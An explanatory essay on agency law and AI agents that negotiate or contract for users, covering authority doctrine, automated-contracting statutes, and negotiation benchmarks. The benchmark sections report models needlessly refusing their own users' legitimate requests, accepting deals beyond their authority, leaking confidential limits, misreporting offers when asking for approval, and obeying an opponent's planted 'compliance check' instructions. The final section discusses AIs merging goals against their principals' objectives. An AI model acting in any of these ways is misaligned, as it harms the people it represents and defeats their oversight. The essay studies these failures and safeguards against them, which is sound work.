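The person who loses under either rule will usually try to recover the loss from the agent. Under § 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who makes a contract for a principal impliedly promises that he has the power to do so. If he lacks that power, the other side can claim from him what it would have gained from the contract. Suppose Pennsylvania's rule frees the saleswoman from the $140,000 settlement and a jury awards her the full $200,000. Her lawyer could then owe the employer the $60,000 difference. He would owe nothing if she had ratified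 the settlement, if he had told the employer he wasn't promising that he had authority, or if the employer knew he had none. The voicemail in *Reutzel* would have protected the lawyer who left it.

In Georgia, the saleswoman has a claim against her lawyer instead. She would have to prove what she would have won at trial, which is much harder than proving what a jury has already awarded.

An honest agent can be liable too. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), English solicitors defended a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane, which had ended their authority. The Court of Appeal ordered them to pay the plaintiff's costs. Under § 3.08 of the American Restatement, the solicitors would probably have kept their authority until they had notice of the client's permanent incapacity, so they would not have broken any promise.

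English judges have generally explained such orders as damages for breaking a promise that the solicitor had authority, as 33 Bedford Row's *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* sets out. *An Unwarranted Approach* (Warents, 2025) argues that several recent decisions wrongly rely on this explanation, and that the orders really come from the court's inherent power. If this is right, a judge has more room to consider whether a solicitor deserves to pay.

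The promise is narrow in any case. In a Court of Appeal judgment published on BAILII, a free archive of British case law, solicitors had sued on behalf of a man whose claim belonged to his trustee in bankruptcy. They had promised only that they had a client of that name who had authorised the lawsuit, not that he had a claim worth bringing.

### Who could have prevented the mistake most cheaply

Rasmusen argues that one economic test underlies the doctrines that bind principals, and that it helps to justify and clarify them. He starts with cases where the agent has fled or has no money, so either the principal or the third party must bear the loss. Under the test, the loss should fall on whichever of them could have avoided the mistake at lower cost.

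He models a principal who values some goods at *V*ₚ and a third party who can make them for *V*ₜ. The agent costs *c*ₐ to use. With probability *f*, the agent orders the wrong goods, which are worth *X* less to the principal. The principal can spend *c*ₚ on precautions, such as choosing and supervising the agent, and the third party can spend *c*ₜ, for example on phoning the principal. Both kinds of spending reduce *f*. The total gain from the deal is

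(*V*ₚ − *V*ₜ) − *f*(*c*ₚ, *c*ₜ)*X* − *c*ₐ − *c*ₚ − *c*ₜ.

Ideally, the principal and the third party would each spend money on precautions as long as each extra dollar prevented at least a dollar of expected loss. But if unauthorised deals always bind the principal, the third party has no reason to check the agent's authority, and if they never do, the principal has too little reason to supervise the agent. Splitting the loss doesn't solve the problem. If a $60 precaution would prevent $100 of expected loss, someone who bears half of the loss would save only $50 and wouldn't take the precaution. Rasmusen acknowledges that putting the whole loss on whichever side could have prevented it more cheaply also leaves the other side with too little reason to be careful, but he defends this as a rule that judges and juries can use.

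The idea that a loss should fall on whoever could more easily have prevented it explains many results well. That is usually the principal, who normally chooses, instructs and monitors the agent. In *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), brewers bought a pub, kept its former owner as manager and forbade him to buy cigars. His name was still over the door, and a supplier who sold him cigars on credit thought he owned the place. The court made the brewers pay. They could control the manager, whereas the supplier didn't know he had a principal.

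Under the test, the third party should also lose in some cases. For example, a man tells a seller that his agent may buy sheep once the price of wool abroad reaches a certain level, and the agent falsely says that it has. The seller could have checked the price, so the man isn't bound. In *Porter v. Wertz* (1979), a delicatessen employee who had no right to sell a painting sold it to a buyer through an art dealer. The dealer could have learned where the employee worked with one phone call, and the court ruled against the dealer when the painting's owner sued.

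Unauthorised settlements are a harder test. In *Reutzel*, the defendants could have avoided the problem for nothing by believing the voicemail. In an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Rothman v. Fillette* (1983), a lawyer accepted $7,000 for an injured client without authority, forged his signature and kept the money. The client found out and tried to reopen the case almost five years later. The court made the client bear the loss because he had put the lawyer in a position of trust. Rasmusen agrees with the result because insurers would have to spend a lot checking signatures to catch a rare forgery.

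In ordinary cases, which involve no forgery, the test favours Pennsylvania's rule more than Rasmusen's general preference for binding principals would suggest. Suppose an unauthorised settlement costs a client $50,000 on average and happens in one case in 500, for an expected loss of $100 per case. A defendant can ask for the client's signature before treating the case as closed, which costs perhaps $20, and most defendants want a signed release anyway. The client could research her lawyer's record and ask to see all his letters, but that would cost her far more and might not prevent the mistake. Rasmusen points out that a principal can often spread the cost of testing an agent over many transactions. Here the defendant's side usually has that advantage, because an injured person may hire one trial lawyer in her life, while an insurer settles thousands of claims.

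One defense of Georgia's rule is that the client can protect herself even more easily by writing to the defendant that nothing binds her until she signs, which is effective under *Brumbelow*. But she has to know to write the letter, and the defendant's lawyer is much more likely to know the rule than she is. Asking the opposing lawyer about his authority isn't a good substitute for a signature. Parness and Bartlett think lawyers shouldn't reveal the extent of their authority to an opponent, because it is confidential and could show how little the client would accept.

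The test has two other weaknesses. First, it doesn't describe all of the law. In *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that people who deal with the federal government must find out for themselves what its agents may do. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that farmers don't have time to read every new regulation. Second, the test treats the loss *X* as money. A client who wanted a public verdict and got a cheque has lost something the test doesn't count, which is another reason to ask for her signature.

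### Contracts made by software

The agents discussed so far have been people. The orthodox view is that a computer program can't be an agent in law, even when it acts as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). On this view, an AI agent's acts have to count as someone else's, and lawmakers have mostly attributed them to its user.

American law has had rules on this since 1999, when the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act was completed. Every state except New York has enacted it. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each one. In their comments, the drafters describe it as a tool of the person who uses it, despite the name. They also foresaw that software might one day learn from experience, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

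Under § 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms. A program and a person can also form one. The section removes the objection that nobody consciously agreed, but leaves the contract's terms and validity to other law.

Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes, but mostly ones they make themselves. Suppose a man orders 100 cartons of eggs from a shop's automated system when he meant to order 10, and the system never gives him a chance to correct the number. He can cancel if he tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the eggs and hasn't benefited from them. Only an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program has this right, so it doesn't cover a user whose own program made the error.

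Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Its user would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer who has simply paid too much. A human assistant who spent $150 on a delivery when told to spend at most $100 might have to pay the $50 difference herself, as Riedl and Desai explain, but a bot has no money to pay with.

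The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which the United Nations' trade law commission wrote for countries to enact, follows the same approach with a broader exception. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's acts. Otherwise, an act is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. Under article 8, the other party can't rely on an act that the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If a program offers a $2 million machine for $20, the buyer should realise that something is wrong, whereas the egg seller has no such reason for doubt.

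The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has written model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. They also start by attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer. But they focus more on the assistant's supplier, which should disclose conflicts of interest and let consumers set and change the criteria the assistant uses. This makes sense because the person who asks an assistant to order groceries didn't design it and can't inspect it. Under Rasmusen's test, the supplier will often be the cheapest avoider, although it may not be a party to the purchase.

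*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about a company's chatbot, is less relevant to contracts than it may seem. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the discount. It in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as responsible for itself.

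Moffatt won about C$650 for the fare difference, plus interest and fees, because the airline had negligently given him wrong information. The tribunal didn't decide that the chatbot had made a contract at the lower fare. The tribunal was also a small-claims body whose decisions don't bind other courts. The case is good authority that a company can't avoid liability by blaming its chatbot, but it doesn't settle when a program's promise binds the person or company using it.

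*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, is closer to that problem. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange left few prices available, and a trading firm's software sold at about 250 times the market rate to other customers' automated accounts. The exchange reversed the trades, and the firm sued. The exchange argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that the firm had exploited. Because the software only followed its programmer's instructions, the majority looked at what he had known and found that he hadn't known of any mistake. The contracts therefore stood, and the exchange had broken its own agreement by reversing them. One judge dissented. Blycha and colleagues think relying on a programmer's state of mind becomes more artificial as programs behave in ways their operators never considered.

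### Does the user lose a protection?

If a human buyer goes too far, the company that employs her can defend itself by showing that she had no actual authority and that the supplier had no good reason to think she did. If the law treats an AI agent as the company's tool, this defence seems to disappear. The supplier doesn't have to show that the software had authority, because legally the company made the agreement itself.

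In many cases this doesn't change the outcome. A company can't rely on a secret $50,000 limit on its vice-president's authority against a supplier who reasonably trusts the vice-president, and it couldn't rely on a secret limit in its software either. If the supplier knows about the limit, ordinary contract law should protect the company in both cases, because the supplier couldn't reasonably take a $60,000 order as a real commitment. If the price is absurd, the law of mistake may protect the company where a supplier's claim of apparent authority would have failed.

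The loss is more serious for terms that look normal but that an ordinary employee couldn't accept. Suppose a buyer for a furniture maker orders $40,000 of timber and signs the seller's form, which pledges the company's warehouse as security for all its future debts. If the buyer is a junior employee, the seller will struggle to show that it reasonably believed she could pledge the warehouse, because a general grant of authority normally leaves out such acts. If an AI agent accepts the same form, the seller can argue that the company agreed to every term. The company would then have to prove a mistake that the seller should have noticed, and the seller may answer that businesses often give such security. Attribution could therefore remove the rules on reserved decisions in the cases where they matter most.

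There are still good arguments for attributing the contract to the user. The user chooses the software, decides what it can do and profits from its speed, while the seller can't look inside it. If users could disown any surprising contract, they could keep the good bargains and reject the bad ones, which the timing rule for ratification tries to prevent. Sellers might then refuse to deal with AI agents or insist on human confirmation every time. Other law also still applies, so a statute that requires a notary or a signed deed for a mortgage still requires it when software negotiates the terms.

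These arguments justify holding users to routine purchases, but they don't justify letting a seller rely on a pledge of the warehouse without asking anyone. A court could start by attributing the software's acts to the company and still ask whether a reasonable seller would have believed that the company had given this software power over this kind of term. That would put the burden back on the seller for unusual concessions, while the company would still be bound by an ordinary order for timber.

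Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law could produce similar results, but the outcome would depend on what the user could reasonably have expected. Writing about liability for harm, Blycha and colleagues argue that published cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions make such behaviour foreseeable, even if nobody could predict the particular act. If courts applied that reasoning to article 8, every new incident would make the exception harder to use. It would be better to ask whether the user could have expected this kind of commitment than whether the user knew that AI agents sometimes misbehave.

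A credential that an AI agent shows to the other side could also restore some of the old protection. If the credential stated that the software could order timber but couldn't give security, the seller would have notice of the limit, much like the opponent who receives a client's letter under *Brumbelow*. But Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential that overstates the software's permission could itself create apparent authority. It probably should, by analogy with the vice-president's business cards, because the company issued it.

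Recent American law has moved towards holding users and suppliers responsible. A California statute that took effect in January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that they didn't cause the harm. The statute covers claims for harm, not whether a contract exists. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which supplies AI screening software, had acted as an agent of employers. The alleged agent was the supplier, which can be sued and can pay, not its software. Neither the statute nor the ruling settles what happens when an AI agent accepts a term that its user would never have approved.

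### Deals that no court can reverse

All these remedies depend on a court with power over the people involved, and most also depend on a transaction that can still be undone. The Reutzels could go back to their lawsuit because nobody had paid them and the case was still open. Rothman's case had been closed for years when he discovered the forgery. Pennsylvania had a fund that could compensate him for his lawyer's dishonesty, but only with money.

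Money compensates well for a loss that has a price, as with overpriced eggs and most timber, provided somebody can pay. It works badly if an AI agent reveals a company's unpatented formula to a competitor in exchange for a discount. A judge can cancel the discount and order the competitor not to use the formula, but the competitor's chemists will still know it. If the AI agent instead pays an anonymous seller in cryptocurrency, the company may have a strong claim but be unable to identify anyone to sue.

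In *Quoine*, the exchange could reverse the trades before any judge heard the case, because it controlled the accounts. The court could later hold it liable because it was an identifiable company subject to Singapore's courts. A ruling that an agent had no authority won't recover the assets if no court can compel the party that controls them.

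## Setting limits for an AI agent that negotiates

Someone who wants an AI agent to negotiate for her can prevent many of these disputes by deciding beforehand what it may agree to. A lawyer already knows to check with his client before settling, but an AI agent may not do so unless its mandate (the full set of instructions, limits and approval rules it works under) requires it.

### A mandate for a deposit dispute

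Suppose Nadia has moved out of a rented flat, and her landlord is keeping her $1,200 deposit because he says she scratched the floor. She asks an AI agent to email him and get the money back.

She starts with the price. For $1,000 she would happily forget about the whole thing. Below $800 she would rather go to a small claims court, even though it would cost her a fee and a day off work. In between, her answer would depend on how the dispute was going. She then thinks about what else the landlord might ask for, and writes:

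1. Accept any offer of $1,000 or more without asking me, unless rule 4 applies.
2. Ask me about any offer of at least $800 but less than $1,000.
3. Refuse any offer below $800.
4. Whatever the amount, ask me before agreeing to anything except that he pays and I drop my claim to the deposit.
5. Apply the same limits to offers you make.
6. Don't tell him any of these figures.

The exact wording of rule 2 matters because "From $800 to $999" would leave out an offer of $999.50, and nobody could be sure what the software would do with it. Nadia should also say what counts as $1,000, because the landlord might offer it in ten monthly instalments or as credit towards the rent on another of his flats. Without rule 5, the AI agent could propose $850 itself, and Nadia might have a deal she had never seen as soon as the landlord said yes.

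Rule 4 protects Nadia against terms she hasn't thought of. She can't list every unusual request, but she can say which terms are ordinary and reserve decisions about the rest for herself. She would probably want to decide herself whether to admit scratching the floor, delete an honest review of the building, or promise never to discuss the dispute. Under comment h, a human agent should ask about most such terms anyway, but with a written rule Nadia doesn't have to rely on a model to recognize that it should ask.

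She also needs a rule for offers that expire before she replies. It is safer for the agent to treat her silence as a refusal, though she will sometimes miss a good offer.

### One offer, two reasons to ask

The landlord offers $950 in return for a release of all claims arising from the tenancy. The AI agent has to ask Nadia about the price, because $950 falls in the range she reserved for her own decision. It also has to ask her about the release, whatever the price.

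Dropping the deposit claim is an ordinary part of getting paid, as it was for the cyclist. But "all claims" may cover much more. Suppose a leak in the landlord's roof ruined Nadia's $700 laptop, and she has an even chance of making him pay for it. Giving up that claim costs her $350 on average, so the offer is worth about $600 to her, well below her minimum.

If the landlord raised his offer to $1,100 and kept the release, the price would be within her limits, but the AI agent would still have to ask her about the release. If he dropped the release and stayed at $950, it would have to ask her only about the price. Software that checked only the price against her limits would accept the $1,100 offer and give up her laptop claim.

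The question to Nadia has to mention both points. If the AI agent writes "He offers $950, shall I accept?" and she says yes, she has approved a price without knowing what she is giving up for it. A better request would quote the landlord, explain that the release might cover the laptop, and say when the offer ends. It could also suggest a counteroffer of $950 for the deposit claim alone.

### How well models follow a mandate

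In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested AI agents with mandates much like Nadia's. In one scenario, Ethan has received a $5,450 hospital bill. His AI agent may settle for $2,650 or less, must ask him before agreeing to anything between that and $3,600, and must never agree to more. It must also ask before sharing his pay stubs, and must not mention his inheritance.

The hospital gives patients below a certain income 55% off if they document what they earn. If Ethan qualifies, the discount would reduce his bill to about $2,450, which the AI agent could accept without asking him. The agent should therefore ask him early on whether it may send his pay stubs, because sending them without asking would break his instructions, and never raising the question might lose him the discount.

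The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 252 such situations, including deposit disputes, refunds and used-car purchases. Each appears seven times, and the other side uses a different tactic each time, which makes 1,764 scenarios. On each turn, for up to ten turns, the agent writes a message and chooses an action, such as proposing an amount, accepting an offer, sharing a document or asking the user.

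Scripts control the other two parties. The opponent concedes more when it receives relevant evidence. If the AI agent reveals the user's reservation value (the worst terms the user would accept), the opponent offers exactly those terms and makes no further concessions. The simulated principal answers requests for approval, and in 30% of the scenarios it tightens the mandate on the third turn. In 10% of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists, so the AI agent should walk away.

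Liu counts an episode as a faithful success if the AI agent reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. He ran 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on the 1,435 scenarios he had set aside for testing. Their faithful success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based program scored 92%, which shows that the tasks are solvable, but it had the advantage of rules based on knowledge of how the scenarios were built, such as the words that appear in the titles of sensitive documents.

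Models breached their authority in 2–23% of episodes, by accepting an offer that needed approval or sharing a protected document without permission. Models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes, so the number of deals is a reasonable way to rank them. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular deal involved a breach. Across models, 48% of agreements involved at least one, ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst.

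Most models revealed the user's limit more often than they broke it. They agreed to something worse than the limit in 1–26% of episodes and told the other side what it was in 2–80%. One AI agent disputing an internet bill asked for a $165 credit but added that its client would complain to the authorities unless the credit was at least $145, and it got $145.

The mandate also has to be current. After the principal tightened its limit, 13% of the agreements that models reached satisfied only the old limit. Suppose Nadia finds photographs showing that the scratches were there when she moved in, and raises her minimum from $800 to $1,100. An AI agent that accepts $1,020 the next day is following instructions she has withdrawn. Human agents forget new instructions too, but software can check the current mandate immediately before it accepts any offer.

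Among the tactics that changed only the opponent's wording, hidden instructions raised the share of episodes with a breach the most, by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent. For example, an opponent might include a fake "compliance check" in a message, telling AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number. False deadlines had almost no effect.

### Why a guard on acceptances wasn't enough

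Ordinary code, rather than the model, can enforce the limits. Before the agent sends an acceptance, a short program can compare the amount with the mandate and stop the deal if it needs approval. Liu tried such a guard on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Authority breaches fell from 12% of episodes to 2%, and agreements below the user's limit disappeared. However, faithful success rose only from 30% to 33%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

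The guard checked binding steps but not messages. With it in place, the model still disclosed something confidential in 57% of episodes, so faithful success couldn't have exceeded 43% however well the guard worked. Code can also block a bad deal, such as a settlement at $780, but the AI agent still has to persuade the landlord to pay more.

The guard is still useful. Stating a limit weakens Nadia's position, but she can still refuse the offer that follows, whereas an unauthorised agreement may bind her. Counting each as one failed episode hides this difference.

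The guard is harder to build for email, though. In the benchmark, accepting an offer is a separate action that code can recognise. In an email to the landlord, "That works for us, please send the money" might commit Nadia just as firmly, and a program that looks for a formal acceptance could miss it. She could have the AI agent say in its first message that nothing is final until she confirms it. The landlord would then know that the AI agent's authority is limited, but wouldn't learn any figures.

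She could also keep the $800 figure from the model altogether, so that the model can't reveal it. The model's instructions would let it accept $1,000 and require it to pass along any lower offer, while separate code would reject offers below $800. The disclosure scenarios in *Loyal Agents* (2026), another set of tests, are similar in that the AI agent never needs the private information to complete the task. In real negotiations, private information can be useful, as Ethan's pay stubs were.

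Instructions alone worked less well. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a checklist of an agent's duties, the model obeyed far fewer of the opponent's hidden instructions, but faithful success stayed at 30%. A longer set of warnings, which described the opponent as an adversarial stranger, cut confidentiality breaches from 54% of episodes to 35%, but it also cut deals from 59% of episodes to 26%, and faithful success fell to 23%.

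These results come from synthetic cases in English, and none of the models tested were frontier commercial ones. Liu also turned off extended reasoning in the models that offer it, so those models may do better in normal use. The scripted opponent exploits a disclosed limit more aggressively than current language models usually do, which makes disclosure look more harmful than it often would be. But the tests don't count hints or patterns of concessions that give a limit away.

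For someone like Nadia, the larger gap is that each scenario is about a single amount. The mandates cover prices, documents and secrets, but the opponent never offers a good price in exchange for a release of all claims, so a model could score 100% without facing the second reason for asking her.

### Refusing too much and bargaining too little

An AI agent that refuses to say anything will protect every secret, but it won't get its principal what they want. PrincipalBench, the 75-item benchmark in Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), therefore penalises both leaks and needless refusals. In one item, an agent selling a car for $15,000 mustn't reveal that the owner would take $12,000. In another kind of item, a principal asks for a summary of her own notes, and the agent fails only if it refuses.

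Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells AI agents for disputes over bills and subscriptions, so he has an interest in the subject, though the results don't make the industry look especially good. Of 13 models, nine failed in fewer than 20% of runs, and these nine leaked about as often as they refused a legitimate request. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54–75% of runs, almost always because they refused something they should have done.

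Qwen3.5-27B looked quite different in Liu's tests. It had the fifth-best rate of faithful success, at 50%, and disclosed the user's limit in a third of episodes. The same model can apparently seem too secretive in one test and too talkative in another. The tests differ in their prompts, opponents and scoring, so nobody should choose an AI agent for a real negotiation based on one benchmark.

Li and Shi tried several ways to reduce leaks without causing more refusals, including detailed instructions and further training of small models. Each either reduced one problem and worsened the other, or didn't clearly help. Their conclusion that the trade-off is a structural limit seems too strong, because the rule-based program in Liu's benchmark reached plenty of deals and leaked nothing. The tasks aren't identical, and the program had inside knowledge, but its results show that keeping secrets and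 bargaining are at least compatible. Li and Shi's evidence better supports a limit on the training methods they tried.

One of their experiments suggests that some refusals occur because an AI agent mistakes its own user for the opponent. After reading warnings about adversarial strangers, an agent wrongly refused its user nine times on 12 items designed to provoke this mistake. A one-line label on each message, showing whether it came from the user or somebody else, reduced the wrongful refusals to three.

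Neither benchmark's headline figure shows how good a deal the AI agent got. Suppose Nadia's landlord would pay up to $1,150. Her minimum is $800, so there is $350 to bargain over. A $1,000 settlement gets her $200 of that, or 57%, while an $810 settlement gets her $10, or 3%. Both are above her minimum, and if she approved the $810 when asked, both comply with her mandate.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) measures this share directly for four commercial models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash). As buyers, they nearly always closed the deal but won almost none of the available value. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of its purchases, failing to gather information or push for a better price. The other three usually followed a sensible process and still got poor prices in about 90% of their purchases. They did better at arranging meetings. Telling the models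 to work hard for the user helped GPT-5.4 most but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

The seller in these tests was always Gemini 3 Flash and always made the first offer, so the figures might be different against a human seller. They still suggest that Nadia shouldn't set her automatic acceptance level at the lowest amount she can bear, because an AI agent that settles too easily will tend to settle near that level. When an offer falls in the range where the agent has to ask her, she can send it back to negotiate for more.

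*BazaarBench* (2026) reports more encouraging results from simulated second-hand markets. Under ordinary instructions, about 72% of GPT-5.5's purchases cost no more than 80% of the baseline price for that category. When its instructions included targets and deadlines, 98% did. But in the same condition, only 14 of 60 GPT-5.5 agents met both their selling and buying targets. A price ceiling is easier to meet than a target because a buyer can always refuse an expensive item but can't make anyone trade.

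### Recording what the AI agent may do

A mandate is more useful if other software can check it. Many apps already receive permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing her password. The program receives a token, a digital pass that lists what the program may do, such as read her email. The token can expire after a set time.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that such tokens don't suit AI agents well, because a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while an AI agent may take steps nobody listed or pass part of the job to another AI agent. They propose permissions that a system checks against current conditions at each step, and that get narrower every time one AI agent delegates to another. For example, Nadia's AI agent could ask a second one to search her photographs for pictures of the floor.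 The second would get access to her photo folder for an hour, but not to her email or bank account. This is a research design from Huawei, with proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, so we don't yet know how well it works for ordinary users.

In *Delegation Rights*, the economists Zhang and Xu (2026) define what the user hands over as a right to have software use an account in her name until she withdraws that right. The AI agent doesn't become a new owner of the account, and it can do only what her existing permissions allow.

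A website may still refuse to deal with Nadia's AI agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that American platforms have almost unlimited discretion to block AI agents, even ones that users have authorised. Pattison and colleagues see signs in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, that courts may require permission from both the user and the platform. If Nadia's landlord handles deposits through a website that bans automated access, her instructions may not be enough. Pattison and colleagues would instead presume that a user may normally send an AI agent to any site she may use herself. Zhang and Xu would protect only certified AI agents, because careless automation can also harm people other than the user.

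All of this concerns access, which is different from authority to make a deal. Permission to send email from Nadia's account covers both "Here are the photographs" and "I accept your offer and release all claims." Her record therefore needs more than a list of accounts and actions.

An AI agent negotiating for a tenant should keep her general instructions separate from her approval of a particular deal. The instructions set out her goals and the limits of the agent's authority. An approval should name the landlord, the amount, the payment date and every other term, and should expire with the offer. If she approves $950 with a release limited to claims about the deposit, but the landlord's final document releases all claims, her approval doesn't cover it and the agent has to ask again.

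Payments need the same separation. A man who tells an AI agent to find running shoes for under $120 has stated a general intention. If he then approves a particular pair at $112 from a named shop, he has agreed to one purchase. The record needs his instruction to show whether the agent searched for what he wanted, and his approval to show whether he had seen the shoes.

### What a user's approval shows

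AI developers already let users set different permissions for some kinds of action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of a user who always lets the company's model Claude read her calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. This distinction is sensible because reading a calendar commits her to nothing, while other people may rearrange their day around an invitation.

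Anthropic says that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated requests for approval cause friction and users sometimes tune them out. A user who does so keeps formal authority, but the AI agent gains most of the real authority. Anthropic therefore added a mode to Claude Code, its programming tool, in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan at the start and can still step in later. The company finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

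Approving a plan works well when the user can foresee the important steps, as a programmer often can. It works less well in a negotiation, because the other side hasn't made its offer yet. Nadia might approve a plan to ask for $1,200, send the photographs and settle for around $1,000. She would still know nothing about the release, so the AI agent would have to ask her again when the landlord proposed it.

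A user's approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully she reviews requests. Suppose she approves 95 of 100. If only five were bad and she refused those five, she made no mistakes. If 20 were bad, she let at least 15 of them through. Even a user who approves everything may have read every word, if the AI agent only asks about sensible things.

A developer could learn more by mixing in requests that a careful user should refuse, such as a settlement at $950 with a release hidden in the second paragraph, and counting how many users notice. The developer would have to ensure that these test deals never took effect. Measuring how long users spend on each request would also help, though a short request about a familiar bill may need only a few seconds.

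Even attentive users may struggle to judge what they see. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the agents then bargained without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades people actually carried out. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

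Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people were given a weaker model without being told. The stronger model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold it for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results from the weaker one.

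The participants were volunteers from one company, trading cheap goods with colleagues, and they judged the deals afterwards. Many may not have cared about three dollars. But a person can be content with a result without knowing a better one was available. Nadia would have the same problem if asked to accept $950, because she can't see what the landlord would have paid. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy AI agents to trade without sign-off.

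The request itself can also mislead the principal. In Liu's tests, some models asked for approval of an amount the other side hadn't offered. The worst did so in 27% of episodes, and each of the others in at most 7%. The simulated principal always applied its limit, but a person reading her phone on a bus might approve $950 without noticing that the landlord had written $905. That is a good reason to show his message next to the approval button.

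## Whether an AI agent may trade away its principal's core objectives

If Nadia's AI agent settles for too little, she loses a few hundred dollars and can give it better instructions next time. In a value handshake, an AI agent would agree to become part of a system that pursues the other side's goals as well as its principal's.

No existing AI system can merge with a rival in this way, and no court has had to consider one that did, so the law provides only analogies.

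### Merging instead of fighting

Scott Alexander, an American essayist, described the idea in *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans build a superintelligent AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, each would risk destruction and spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be too weak to resist a third party. If both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

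An AI that values clips and one that values tacks could divide the universe between them. Alexander thinks they would have a better option if they trusted each other. If both agree that the clip AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict, they can both replace their programming with that of an agreed successor, which values clips and tacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor can put every resource to its best use without trading, and it deals with outsiders as a single agent.

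Dai (2008) reached a similar idea in *trade or merge?* by thinking about companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those problems but makes it harder for the owners to control the people who run the business. Dai thought that two AIs could merge without the control problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, checking its goal while building it, and then transferring everything they have to it. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

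*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* raises two doubts about whether AIs could merge. Future AIs may have no explicit utility function (a rule that scores every outcome) to average, and they may learn as little from reading each other's code as two people would from each other's brain scans. These are good reasons to doubt that systems like today's could merge, since nobody can reliably determine a large neural network's goal by inspecting it. They apply less to much more capable AIs, which might be able to design a successor whose goal both sides can check.

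In both Alexander's story and Dai's argument, the AIs act for themselves, but the question of authority arises only if an AI still has a principal.

### Clips, tacks and the weight between them

Suppose the clip AI acts for a clip company and the tack AI for a tack company, and each company cares only about how many of its products exist. The companies are in dispute over 100 units of material. Sixty units are resource P, and each can make two clips or one tack. The other 40 are resource T, and each can make one clip or two tacks.

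| Arrangement | Clips | Tacks |
|---|---|---|
| Split each resource 60–40 | 96 | 56 |
| Split each resource 60–40, then swap 24 units of T for 24 of P | 120 | 80 |
| Merge, with a weight of 0.6 on clips | 120 | 80 |
| Merge, with a weight of 0.7 on clips | 160 | 0 |

Under the simple split, the clip AI gets 36 units of P and 24 of T, and the tack AI gets 24 of P and 16 of T. Both then make some of their products from the wrong material.

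The merged system with a weight of 0.6 gives each clip 0.6 points and each tack 0.4. A unit of P is worth 1.2 points as clips and 0.4 as a tack, while a unit of T is worth 0.6 as a clip and 0.8 as tacks, so the system makes clips from all of P and tacks from all of T. But the companies can get the same result by trading. If the clip AI trades its 24 units of T for the tack AI's 24 units of P, each AI has only the material that suits it, and neither has changed its objective.

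At a weight of 0.7, a unit of T is worth 0.7 points as a clip and only 0.6 as tacks, so the merged system makes no tacks. Any weight between one-third and two-thirds produces the same output, but just above two-thirds the tack company loses everything. Its negotiator could therefore move from 0.60 to 0.66 without conceding anything, but moving from 0.66 to 0.67 would concede the whole objective.

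Neither company should accept less than it could expect from fighting. The winner would take all 100 units, enough for 160 clips or 140 tacks. With a 60% chance of winning, the clip company could expect an average of 96 clips. The tack company, with a 40% chance, could expect 56 tacks. These are the same amounts as in the simple split. If the fighting destroyed a quarter of the material, they would fall to 72 and 42. Both companies should prefer the swap or the merger at 0.6 to a fight, but the tack company would do better to fight than to merge at 0.7.

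The weight also has no definite meaning until the parties agree on units. Suppose they set the weight on clips at 0.6 but count tacks in pairs. A unit of T then makes either one pair of tacks, worth 0.4 points, or one clip, worth 0.6. Maximizing points again means making no tacks, even though the agreed weighting is still 60–40.

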